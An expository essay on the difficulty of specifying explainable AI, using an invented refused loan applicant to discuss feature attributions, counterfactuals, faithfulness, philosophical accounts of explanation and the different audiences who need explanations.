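# Why explainable AI is hard to specify: who has to understand, and what changes when a person uses the explanation

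## What does a request for explainable AI leave unsaid?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that develops methods for showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the demand for such explanations to the 1970s, when MYCIN, an early medical program, already had a sizeable component for explaining its advice. Demand has grown as AI systems have come to influence who gets a loan or a job, and as they have become harder to understand.

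In his speech *The future of regulation*, Woolard (2019), then a director of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator, noted a growing consensus that automated decisions need to be "explainable". He then asked to whom: an informed expert, the firm's chief executive, or the consumer? Seven years later, definitions of explainability still differ on who must understand the decision, and some don't specify anyone.

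### A model and a refused loan

A model here is a rule for turning inputs into an output, which a computer has worked out from past cases. A lender might have records of a hundred thousand past borrowers, showing what each one earned, whether they missed payments, and whether they eventually defaulted (failed to repay). A training program adjusts the rule until its predictions fit those records. The lender can then enter a new applicant's details and get a probability of default.

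Some models are short enough to read. A small decision tree is a handful of yes-or-no questions (is the income above £50,000?) that lead to a prediction, and anyone can trace an applicant's path through it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. This doesn't work for models that combine many trees, or for a neural network, which passes the inputs through long chains of arithmetic governed by numbers called weights. People call such a model a black box, though secrecy is often not the obstacle, since a lender that owns the network can print every weight. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, write that such a printout accurately reflects how the network reached its decision, but that nobody could understand it for all but the most trivial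 problems.

Ana is an invented loan applicant. Her lender's model predicts the risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 30%. The average applicant's predicted risk is 20%. Ana's is 38%, so the lender turns her down, and she asks why.

### What she might get back

An explanation is information about why a model produced an output, given to a person called the explainee. When the model is a black box, a second program usually has to construct the explanation afterward, and the result is called a post-hoc explanation. Martens and colleagues find it ironic to remedy one complicated piece of software by adding another.

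The most familiar kind is the feature attribution, which gives each input, or feature, a share of the credit or blame for the output. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, is a widely used example. It starts from a base value, the prediction for an applicant about whom the model knows nothing, and adds one share per feature until the total equals the output:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the model's output for this applicant, φ₀ is the base value, and each remaining φ is the share of one of the M features. Ana's missed payment adds 12 points, her short time in her job adds 8, and her savings take off 2:

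20 + 12 + 8 − 2 = 38

To find the shares, the program reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one moves the expected prediction, and averages those movements over every possible order. The order matters because a missed payment may move the prediction more after the program has revealed a short time in the job. The arithmetic comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of assigning shares makes them add up exactly, gives nothing to an absent feature, and never lowers a feature's share when the model changes to depend more on that feature.

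For an image classifier, the counterpart is a saliency map, which highlights the regions of the image that most influenced the output. On a medical scan, the map might show a bright patch over one part of the lung.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. Ana's would be that, without the missed payment, the model's output would have been 26% and the lender would have approved the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed the idea for automated decisions, states that such explanations are not meant to clarify how the decision came about inside the model.

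Ana's two explanations agree, since 38 minus 12 is 26, but only because the example was invented that way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that most attribution methods measure a feature's contribution relative to some reference group, and that people in high-stakes fields often misread this as the effect of changing the feature. The two numbers can differ even when the model is just a weighted sum. Suppose that a missed payment always adds 15 points, and that one applicant in five has one. Lundberg and Lee's formula for such models multiplies the weight by the feature's distance from its average, so it attributes 15 × (1 − 0.2) = 12 points to Ana's missed payment. But removing the missed payment from her record would lower her risk by the full 15 points, to 23%. An applicant who took "+12" to mean that her risk would fall by 12 points would be wrong, and the explanation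 would not warn her against reading it that way.

Martens and colleagues separate the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A model can predict default well from a feature that is only correlated with the real cause, so a perfect explanation of the model may be a poor explanation of Ana's finances, though she may think it answers both questions.

### Given and understood, faithful and plausible

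Suppose the lender sends Ana the sum. It has given her an explanation, but she may not understand it. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) bases its framework on this distinction. One person reads the evidence and writes an account, and another person with a different background reads that account and may take something else from it. Ana, for example, might conclude that the missed payment made up 12% of the decision.

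*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the FCA, reports an experiment in which 8,860 UK adults judged whether an algorithm had decided credit applications correctly. Participants who saw more of the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident in their judgement but judged worse on average. The applications were made up and the algorithm was simplified, so the result does not settle what real borrowers should receive. It does rule out measuring understanding by how much information the lender hands over, or by asking people whether they feel informed.

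Explanations also differ in how accurately they reflect the model's actual reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this faithfulness and argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that it should be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation.

An explanation can be convincing without being true to the model, and the reverse is also possible. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it. An applicant who had just changed jobs would probably accept this. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, describe a saliency map for cancer images that highlights the name of the hospital. No doctor would accept that as a reason for a diagnosis, but it is true to the model, which had picked up on where the image was taken. Because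 it looks absurd, this explanation is more useful than the credit one to anyone trying to repair the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought it was dangerous to confuse the persuasiveness of an explanation with its faithfulness, because someone like a judge might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake a persuasive explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also showed why we can't test faithfulness by measuring whether people work better with the explanation. A system might highlight words in a text as its reasons, but choose random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, so they would make better decisions even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answer.

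People also cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, if they already knew how the model reasoned, they would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by deleting the words the explanation identifies as important and seeing whether the output changes. Because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, Jacovi and Goldberg recommended treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary from one task or model to another.

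### The gap that an explanation has to cover

Many automated systems run without explaining their decisions. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the examples of sorting mail by postal code and avoiding aircraft collisions. They argue that people do without explanations when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when long study and use have given good grounds for trusting the system even though it is imperfect.

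They propose that the need for an explanation comes from formalising the problem incompletely. A program can only pursue or check a goal that somebody has written down, and sometimes nobody can write down the whole goal.

Safety is one such case, because no engineer can list every situation in which a semi-autonomous car might fail, so no finite set of tests can certify it. Ethics is another. A lender may want its model to be fair, but fairness may be too abstract to encode in full, and even a model with explicit protections for particular groups can carry a bias that nobody thought to look for. Ana's 8 points for a short time in her job would look different if she had left her last job to nurse a parent. A third case is mismatched objectives, where the program optimises a stand-in for the real goal. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol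 without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. They add scientific research, where nobody can fully state in advance what knowledge is, and trade-offs such as privacy against accuracy, where the right balance may be unclear even if each aim is clear.

Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. Likewise, nobody knows whether Ana will default, but the 38% quantifies that uncertainty, so the lender can use it to set a cut-off or a price. Whether it is fair to hold her job history against her is a different kind of unknown. More loan records would make the 38% more precise but would not answer that question, because the model was not trained to predict fairness.

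An explanation is supposed to help when nobody has managed to write down the standard a model should meet. If people can see the model's reasons, they can compare them with that unwritten standard and object. Their judgement fills in the missing part of the specification, which is a statement of what a system must do that is precise enough to check whether it does it. This implies that explanation is a fallback for when the standard can't be formalised. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that some researchers on privacy and fairness had managed to formalise their criteria, and that rigorous work then flourished in those fields without needing interpretability.

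A bank that writes "explainable" into its requirements because it could not spell out "fair" ends up with two terms it cannot check, since explainability is also hard to define. Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if it can explain itself in terms a person understands, but they admit that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive" and describe the prevailing standard of evaluation as "you'll know it when you see it". They went on to propose three levels of evaluation, which differ in how much they involve real people and real tasks.

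We can test whether Ana can spot a mistaken entry in her own record without defining understanding in general. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) ask for something similarly limited: the problem statement does not have to be purely mathematical, but it has to specify what is being explained and to whom.

### A score that needs no reader

To measure the accuracy of the lender's model, by contrast, an auditor runs it on a thousand old loans that were not used in its training and compares its predictions with what the borrowers did. The auditor has to make some choices, such as how much weight to give a wrong refusal relative to a bad loan. Once those choices are written down, any two auditors will get the same figure, whatever they know about credit.

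"Understandable" is incomplete until someone adds "to whom". A credit analyst can easily follow the sum 20 + 12 + 8 − 2, but Martens and colleagues list a SHAP explanation sent to a lay applicant as an example of a bad explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that explanations, unlike prediction tasks, have no ground truth, and that even an explanation that reflects the model correctly still has to be understood by a person.

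Official definitions differ on who must understand the explanation. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, found "no commonly agreed definition of explainability" and collected several. US regulatory agencies refer to "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", without mentioning a reader. One of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, elsewhere refers to what bank personnel reasonably understand. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority wants explanations in non-technical terms. The OECD's principles on AI call for easy-to-understand information for the people affected by the outcome. The lender could satisfy its American supervisors with a technical document that falls short of the OECD's principles because Ana can't easily understand it.

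Researchers also disagree about what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Zhong finds three incompatible usages in the literature: some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some treat it the other way round, and some use the words as synonyms. In the interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 practitioners and academics considered the two terms interchangeable. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) cites a claim that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will, then proposes a general definition of its own. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) instead defines interpretability by a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe the model. Users differ in what they can compute, so a model could be interpretable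 to one user and not to another.

The disagreement over terms matters because the field often lacks another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve and 11% included a study with users. The percentages are rough, because a language model read the papers and its answers were checked by hand in only 25 cases, where it agreed with the researchers 88% of the time. But the gap between 77% and 11% is too wide for that to matter much. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods, 15 said that one of their difficulties was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

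Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a comparison between explainability and deep learning, the technique behind today's neural networks, which worked long before anyone could say why. The comparison supports the reply that theory often lags behind practice. They seem right to reject it, because deep learning's pioneers could tell from their falling error rates that they were making progress, and explainability has no such measure.

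Counterfactual explanations, which Moshkovitz and colleagues give as an example of a well-specified aim, come closest to having a specification. The aim is to find the smallest change to the inputs that flips the decision. A program can search for that change, and an auditor can check it. But the explanation can be faithful to the model and still useless to the applicant, for example if the change is to her age. Whether it helps Ana to learn that the decision would have been different without the missed payment depends on facts about her that are not in the model. She can dispute the entry now if it is a mistake, but if it is correct, she can only wait for it to age.

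## Why does a good explanation depend on who is asking?

The most famous early philosophical account of explanation leaves out the audience. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and a description of the particular conditions. Under this deductive-nomological account, the premises explain the event if they are true and the event follows from them.

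Ana's refusal fits the pattern if the lender's rules stand in for laws of nature:

1. The model outputs 38% for anyone with a missed payment, a short time in their job, and savings like Ana's.
2. The lender refuses anyone whose output is above 30%.
3. Ana has a missed payment, a short time in her job, and those savings.
4. Therefore the lender refuses Ana.

This deduction is valid whoever reads it. It would stay valid if the lender replaced line 1 with the millions of weights in a neural network and the arithmetic that turns them into 38%. Ana couldn't follow that version, but Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions don't require that anyone be able to.

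The deductive account also counts some deductions as explanations when they aren't, whoever is asking. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, someone with the model, Ana's 38% and her other inputs could deduce that she missed a payment, but the 38% wouldn't explain why she missed it. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, writes that the deductive account proved inadequate and that no other theory of scientific explanation has won general agreement since. He sees little use in showing that an explanation of an AI system has the deductive form, because some poor explanations have it too.

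### The alternative a question has in mind

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and we don't know what the question is until we know three things about it. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) describes these as the topic, which is the fact that needs explaining; the contrast class, which is the set of alternatives that might have happened instead; and a relation of relevance, which determines what kind of fact can serve as an answer. The asker assumes that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. The answer has to be both true and relevant.

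The philosopher Garfinkel made a similar case at about the same time, using a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and he supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. This is a good answer to why he robbed banks rather than something else, but it doesn't explain why he was a robber, which is presumably what the journalist wanted to know.

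The alternative that a why-question has in mind is its foil. Ana might ask "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" Or she might have talked to her friend Ben, who got a loan from the same lender, and ask "why me and not Ben, who also missed a payment?" Ben has savings like Ana's, but he has been in his job for eleven years, which takes 6 points off his risk:

20 + 12 − 6 − 2 = 24

Hesslow, another philosopher whose work Miller describes, proposed a test for whether a cause answers a question like this. A cause explains why one case has a property, compared with a set of other cases, if two things hold:

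- Each of the other cases would have had the property too, if the cause had been true of it.
- The original case would not have had the property, if the cause had not been true of it.

His example is a barn that burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The cigarette is a good explanation of the fire, but oxygen isn't, because other barns contain oxygen and don't burn.

To apply the test to Ana, we assume that each feature changes risk by the same amount for every applicant. Ana has nobody particular in mind when she asks about approval, so we can compare her with a typical applicant who has a risk of 20%, no missed payment and an ordinary length of time in the job.

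| Possible cause | Typical applicant, if it were true of them | Ben, if it were true of him | Ana, if it were not true of her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 32%, refused | 24%, approved | 26%, approved |
| Short time in job | 28%, approved | 38%, refused | 30%, approved |

If the comparison is with a typical applicant, the missed payment passes the test, but the short time in the job fails because 8 points would not have taken that applicant over the lender's limit. If the comparison is with Ben, the short time in the job passes. The missed payment fails because Ben also missed a payment and still got his loan. The two questions therefore have different correct answers, even though the model is the same.

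A SHAP explanation also has a foil, although nobody chose it with Ana in mind. The sum 20 + 12 + 8 − 2 explains why her output is 38% rather than the average of 20%. If she wants a comparison with Ben instead, the largest item in the sum doesn't help her.

Temple argued that foils add nothing, because "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about a longer fact. Lipton replied that the two questions need different answers. To explain why a barn burned down and did not stay standing, we would have to give every cause of the fire, including the oxygen, and also say why barns usually survive. Someone who asks why the barn burned down rather than stayed standing only wants to know what made the difference. If Lipton is right, an explainer can answer this second question completely without knowing all the causes, which would help anyone explaining a large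 neural network.

Räz disagrees that every request for an explanation has a foil. Ana may simply want to know what information about her went into the model. If the model is a short formula, she may want to see all of it.

He also warns that a foil can exclude what most needs explaining. When Ana asks why she was refused and Ben wasn't, she takes the model for granted and learns how the two of them differ by its criteria. She doesn't ask why the lender scores people on their time in a job, or why it used a black box when a readable model might have predicted default just as well. Räz suggests that we should sometimes ask whether the lender needs a different model, rather than what the applicant should change to get approved by this one. A contrast can also help us question the model if the foil is another model. If the lender approved Ana in March and refused her in October, the correct explanation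 might be that the lender retrained the model in the summer.

### Why people leave most causes out

These arguments are about what a question means, so they don't depend on how much detail people want. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out what people actually do. He concluded that people ask for explanations relative to a foil, expect one or two causes instead of the complete set, and adjust an explanation to what they think the listener believes. He also found that people prefer causes to statistics. In his example, a student who asks why she got 50% on an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%, even if that's true.

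Some of the best evidence on how people select causes comes from an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky. Participants read a story in which a Mr. Jones dies on his way home when a teenager who has taken drugs drives a truck into his car. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but the psychologist Hilton counted more than 20 events and 30 causes in it. In one version Mr. Jones had taken an unusual route, and in another he had taken his normal route but left early. Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to imagine being his relatives and to complete a sentence that began "if only". Participants tended to pick whatever was unusual about the journey in their version. Those who imagined being the teenager's family instead more often wished away something the teenager had done. People focused on different causes of the same accident depending on whose point of view they took.

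Other experiments in the survey tested the role of foils more directly. Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some people to describe a set of robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a particular category. Those describing the robots mentioned more features overall, while those explaining the category concentrated on the features that distinguished it from another, as we would expect if they were answering a question with a foil.

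Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people adjust their explanations to the listener. They gave participants a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a fight at school, and asked each of them to explain the assault to another person, who was really a researcher. The participants had been told that this person already knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They tended to cite a cause they thought the listener didn't know. An explanation that was informative for one listener would have been redundant for another, although the facts were the same.

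The evidence from these three experiments is about people explaining events to other people, with no AI system involved. Miller's case for applying the findings to AI relies partly on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kinds of explanation from them. That seems plausible for Ana, who would probably ask a bank's software the same question she would ask a loan officer. It's less obvious for an engineer looking for a fault, who may want the full list of causes because she doesn't know which one matters.

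AI researchers had mostly ignored this literature when Miller was writing. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) checked researchers' reading list for a workshop on the subject. Of the 17 papers they judged relevant, only one described an algorithm based on data about how people explain things. They worried that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves. They called their small sample merely illustrative, but the worry makes sense given the experiment with George. People who know a model well may find it hard to guess what someone else doesn't know about it.

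### Would anything that satisfies the listener count?

A good explanation depends on the audience, but satisfying the audience is not enough to make an explanation good. Suppose that Ana believes in astrology and the lender tells her that it refused her because she was born in November. She was born in November and finds this answer satisfying, but the lender has not explained its decision.

Kitcher and Salmon raised a version of this objection against van Fraassen in 1987. His account requires the answer to be true, but as Räz presents the objection, it also lets the context determine what sort of fact is relevant. If the context can make any sort of fact relevant, almost any true statement could explain almost anything, including a true statement about Ana's birthday.

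Miller's survey strengthens the objection, because people's preferences in explanations can lead them away from the truth. Lombrozo gave participants a patient's symptoms, which could come from one disease or from several at once. They preferred the single disease even when she gave them figures showing that the combination was more likely, though the figures weakened the preference. Miller suggests that if the aim is to get people to trust a system or act in some positive way, a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better. A lender that followed this advice could end up giving each applicant whatever explanation satisfied them, whether or not it was accurate.

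We can answer the objection by separating the question from the answer. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes a correct answer from a good answer for a particular audience, and calls for an account that takes the audience seriously without becoming merely subjective. Ana chooses whether to ask about approval or about Ben, but her choice doesn't change the answer to either question. An auditor who had never met her would get the same 38% by running the model with Ben's record and a short time in the job.

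Relevance is also less flexible than the objection implies. In Räz's example, someone asks which small changes to their inputs would reverse a decision. The relevant facts are then those about the model's boundary between the two outcomes. The lender can test the astrological explanation by changing Ana's date of birth and running the model again. If the output stays at 38%, her birthday is irrelevant to her question, even if she believes in astrology.

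This reply deals with the astrologer, but it assumes that a correct answer will be simple enough to understand. Räz argues that an explanation must be both graspable and grounded in facts, and that meeting one requirement makes it harder to meet the other. The complete history of Ana's 38% would include every weight in the model, the training data and how the lender collected it. Nobody could take all of that in, so the explainer has to omit or simplify things, and every deliberate distortion makes the explanation less true. Scientists also disagree about what is graspable, but they can settle it by consensus among people with similar training. Ana doesn't have that training, and an explanation she could understand only after a degree in statistics doesn't help her.

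Philosophers disagree about how much truth an explanation can give up. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that the goal should be for the people concerned to understand the model, and that researchers can't know which explanations to aim for until they know what understanding is. He would relax the requirement that explanations be strictly true, which he thinks is impossible to meet for many machine-learning models. He thinks the best way to understand a black box is through a simpler model that approximates it. For Ana's lender, this might be a small decision tree that matches the neural network's result for 95 out of 100 applicants. The tree could teach someone a lot about how the lender makes decisions. But if Ana is one of the other five, it would give her a reason that had nothing to do with her refusal.

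Räz accepts that simplification is normal in science but asks that explainers at least label it, though he notes that such labels tend to disappear when other people reuse the work. Rudin argues for building models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes. Räz agrees that readable models are preferable where they predict about as well, and he cites results from 2021 suggesting that they do for tabular data (data in rows and columns). Loan records are tabular, so Ana's lender may not have to choose between accuracy and a model it can explain truthfully. A readable model would remove much of the conflict between truth and simplicity, but the lender would still have to find out whether Ana was asking about Ben.

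In Páez's approach, the quality of an explanation depends partly on its purpose. The same is true in Explanatory Pragmatism, a framework that treats explaining as an activity with a goal in a particular situation. Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026) announces a revised version, which draws on research into AI literacy, meaning people's ability to use AI in an informed way.

If the purpose matters this much, we should also ask whether an explanation is the best way to achieve it. Suppose Ana wants to know whether the lender discriminates against carers, who often have gaps in their work history. Her explanation can show that a short time in her job added 8 points, but not how often the lender refuses carers who would have repaid. A comparison of refusal rates could show that without explaining any single decision. Some philosophers criticize the demand for interpretability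 more generally on these grounds. They argue that people often want an explanation as a means to something else, such as a justification or protection from discrimination, and that asking only for explanations can distract from better ways of getting it. That seems right about discrimination, but it is less convincing when Ana wants to find a mistake in her own record, because then she needs to know what the lender used and why it mattered.

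### One record for several questions

If people ask different questions, the obvious solution is to give each audience its own explanation. A lender, for example, might send the applicant a letter, the regulator a report and the engineer a chart. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) took a step in this direction by sorting people by their role in relation to the system.

Each document could be true and the set could still be misleading. The lender might cite only the missed payment in its letter to Ana, but explain in its report to the regulator that time in the job separated her from Ben. Ana would have no reason to suspect that her employment history had mattered. Requiring true answers doesn't prevent this, because the lender can choose which question to answer.

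*Explanation for Whom?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives the example of a developer and a regulator who both read the same feature-attribution plot carefully but disagree about whether it explains anything. Researchers usually judge such a plot by properties like faithfulness, sparsity (how few features it uses) and stability. These properties describe how the plot relates to the model, but not how it relates to the reader's question.

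The paper proposes that records of decisions should be "hospitable", meaning that they contain a marked answer to each of several legitimate questions about a case. All the answers come from the same decision, and the record shows where they diverge instead of merging them into one verdict. The paper argues against both looking for one perfect explanation and producing a separate one for each audience.

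Ana's record might show that the missed payment explains why the lender refused her rather than approving her, and that her time in the job explains why it refused her but approved Ben. It would include a note that the missed payment answers only the first question. If Ana and the regulator could both see the whole record, the lender could no longer give them different accounts without either of them noticing.

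According to Miller's survey, people want one or two causes, so the proposed record, with six answers and notes on how they diverge, may be more than Ana is willing to read. Räz describes the same problem with simplified explanations for lay people. A simple version can mislead them if nobody tells them how it departs from the full story, but telling them may cause the overload it was supposed to prevent. He suggests having an expert guide each person through the difference, but admits that this would be much more expensive. A hospitable record might work if Ana saw the answer to her own question first and could look up the others, but that is a guess that someone would have to test.

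Deciding which questions are legitimate is also harder than it looks. Ana may have good reason to ask why the lender uses this model at all, but a record of one decision can't fully answer that. Her question about Ben has a short, true and relevant answer that she would easily understand, but it would reveal how long Ben has been in his job.

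## Who asks about a model's decision, and what are they owed?

Ana and Ben aren't the only people with an interest in what the lender explains. The engineers who built the model have one too, and so does the regulator who inspects it. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett and colleagues sorted such people into six roles. In the loan case, the roles look like this:

| Role | Who holds it | What they want to do with the answer |
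|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender or an outside developer, and their engineers | Improve the model, for example by making it more accurate or less biased |
| Operator | The employee who enters Ana's details and tells her the result | Make sure the inputs are right, and answer questions about the output |
| Executor | The senior staff who set the 30% limit | Make good lending decisions |
| Decision-subject | Ana | Understand the refusal, challenge it, or get a lower risk score next time |
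| Data-subject | Past borrowers whose records trained the model | Find out how the lender uses their records, and perhaps have it delete them |
| Examiner | The financial regulator or ombudsman | Check the model for bias, or reconstruct a decision after a complaint |

One person can hold several roles, as when someone who plans a drive with a phone app is its operator, executor and decision-subject. A lender splits these roles between people, which affects what each of them can explain. The employee who talks to Ana doesn't really decide, because senior staff have already chosen the rule that turns 38% into a refusal. If Ana asks why the limit is 30%, an explanation of the model won't help the employee answer, since the limit isn't part of the model.

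The past borrowers are easy to forget because they never see an output. If one of them has the lender delete her record, a model that compares each applicant with similar past borrowers changes immediately, but a neural network's weights stay the same until the lender retrains it. Tomsett and colleagues point out that she may want to know this before she asks for the deletion.

Examiners, unusually, need to see the explanation of an old decision exactly as it would have been at the time. The lender must either have stored the explanation or be able to run the same model again on the same inputs. Rerunning the model could be very expensive if it keeps learning from new cases. It could also conflict with past borrowers' wishes to have their records deleted. If the model consults its records directly, deleting one may leave the regulator unable to reproduce Ana's 38%.

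### Why a role is a poor guide to what someone needs

Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about how to apply the roles to a system that advises doctors on treatment. The doctor seems to be the executor, because the doctor uses the system's advice to choose which options to offer and would have to answer to a medical authority for that choice. But the patient ultimately decides whether to have the treatment, or a parent or guardian does if the patient can't. In their published list, they include both patients and medical professionals as executors.

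The label was meant to help a designer decide what to explain, but here it doesn't help much. The doctor may want to know which test results the system relied on. A terminally ill patient may care more about whether a recommendation favors a longer life over a more comfortable one.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, also object to sorting people by role, because a role combines what people know with what they need, and the two can vary separately. An auditor might want the same detail about individual features as an engineer, without having the engineer's training. Some researchers instead sort people on a scale from novice to expert. Suresh and colleagues object that this ignores what people have learned from experience and treats them as fixed, when what they need from an explanation may change as they use a system.

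Their alternative describes knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal, like the theory in a textbook; instrumental, like skill with a tool; or personal, like memories of one's own life. Each kind can be about machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. If Ana taught statistics, for example, her formal knowledge would help her follow the model's arithmetic, but she might know nothing about how banks judge credit. She would also have personal knowledge of why she had changed jobs.

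For needs, they list seven objectives that someone might have:

- debugging or improving the model
- complying with standards or regulations
- deciding how to act on an output
- justifying a decision to someone else
- understanding how one's own data is used
- learning about the subject
- contesting a decision.

People pursue these objectives through smaller tasks, and one task can serve several objectives. A loan officer and Ana might both need to judge whether the 38% is reliable, the officer to decide whether to follow it and Ana to dispute it.

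This scheme's advantage is clearest in debugging, which earlier frameworks usually assigned to engineers. Suppose Ana left her last job to nurse a parent. Nobody at the lender knows that, so if the model treats carers unfairly, Ana may notice before the engineers do, even if only they can fix it.

I am less convinced by another of their proposals, that an explanation of a loan decision is incomplete unless it covers the social background.

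Their examples are redlining, the practice of denying loans to particular neighbourhoods, and the difficulty ex-offenders have finding work. A regulator asking why refusal rates differ between groups would need that history, but it would mostly add length to a letter to Ana about one missed payment.

The more detailed scheme also requires the lender to find out more. The lender can look up Ana's role but would have to ask her what she knows and what she wants to do. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, return to a shorter list of developers, operators, validators and subjects. They warn against relying on job titles and record each group's goal, technical knowledge and knowledge of the field. But they rate subjects low on both kinds of knowledge, which would be wrong for a statistics teacher. They also have no entry for what Ana knows about her own life.

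Researchers have often guessed what each group wants. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) collected 29 aims from more than 100 publications, most of which claimed without testing that explanations would serve those aims. When a publication didn't say who held an aim, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a group themselves, mostly by common sense. They assigned fairness, informed consent, ethics and security to the people affected by decisions. The 29 aims don't include contesting a decision, which Suresh and colleagues included after reading legal scholarship. The computer science literature may therefore have overlooked one of the main reasons an applicant would ask for an explanation.

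### Gaming, copying and other people's data

The lender has reasons to tell Ana less than she wants to know. One is that applicants might game a system they understand well. How serious this risk is depends on the feature. Ana can't undo her missed payment, so she can't exploit knowing that it counted against her. If she learns that savings lower her risk and starts saving more, she may become more likely to repay, which would also benefit the lender.

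Gaming is a problem when a feature predicts repayment without causing it. Suppose the model subtracts 9 percentage points from the predicted risk of anyone who applies on a laptop instead of a phone, because laptop users defaulted less often in the past. Ana could borrow a laptop, lower her predicted risk from 38% to 29%, and get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it. If many applicants did this, laptop use would no longer predict repayment, and the lender would make more bad loans until it retrained the model.

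But Ana also has the best grounds for objecting to a feature like this. If the lender keeps it secret to prevent gaming, she can't argue that her choice of device has nothing to do with whether she repays. The lender could avoid the conflict by dropping the feature, though its predictions might get somewhat worse.

Applicants may also differ in how much they gain from explanations. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop where 33 people from industry, law, policy and research discussed a hypothetical tool for screening rental applications. Participants predicted that brokers and well-informed applicants would use the tool's explanations to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants would keep getting rejected. One participant suggested using simpler models, with explanations that people could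 act on.

An explanation can also help a competitor copy the model. Recall the weighted-sum model in which a missed payment always adds 15 points but SHAP gives it a share of 12. One applicant in five has a missed payment, so an applicant without one gets a share of

15 × (0 − 0.2) = −3

A competitor who saw both explanations could subtract −3 from 12 and recover the lender's weight of 15. Copying a neural network would take far more explanations. Still, explanations can sometimes reveal information about a model or its training data, and three organisations interviewed for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) raised concerns about this.

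The training data includes other people's records, so if the lender explained Ana's refusal by describing similar borrowers who had defaulted, it might expose those borrowers. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that a system's owner could withhold this kind of explanation from people in some roles, and could tell outsiders less about the system to protect its intellectual property. The lender would then decide what Ana may know, although it has an interest in her not challenging the refusal.

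### Who gets explanations in practice

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who weren't yet using explainability tools, and the rest discussed how their organisations had used them. Engineers received explanations most often and used them mainly to debug models. None of the eight uses that the study summarises in detail gave explanations to the people the outputs were about. The explanations went to machine-learning engineers in five of them, and to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in the other three.

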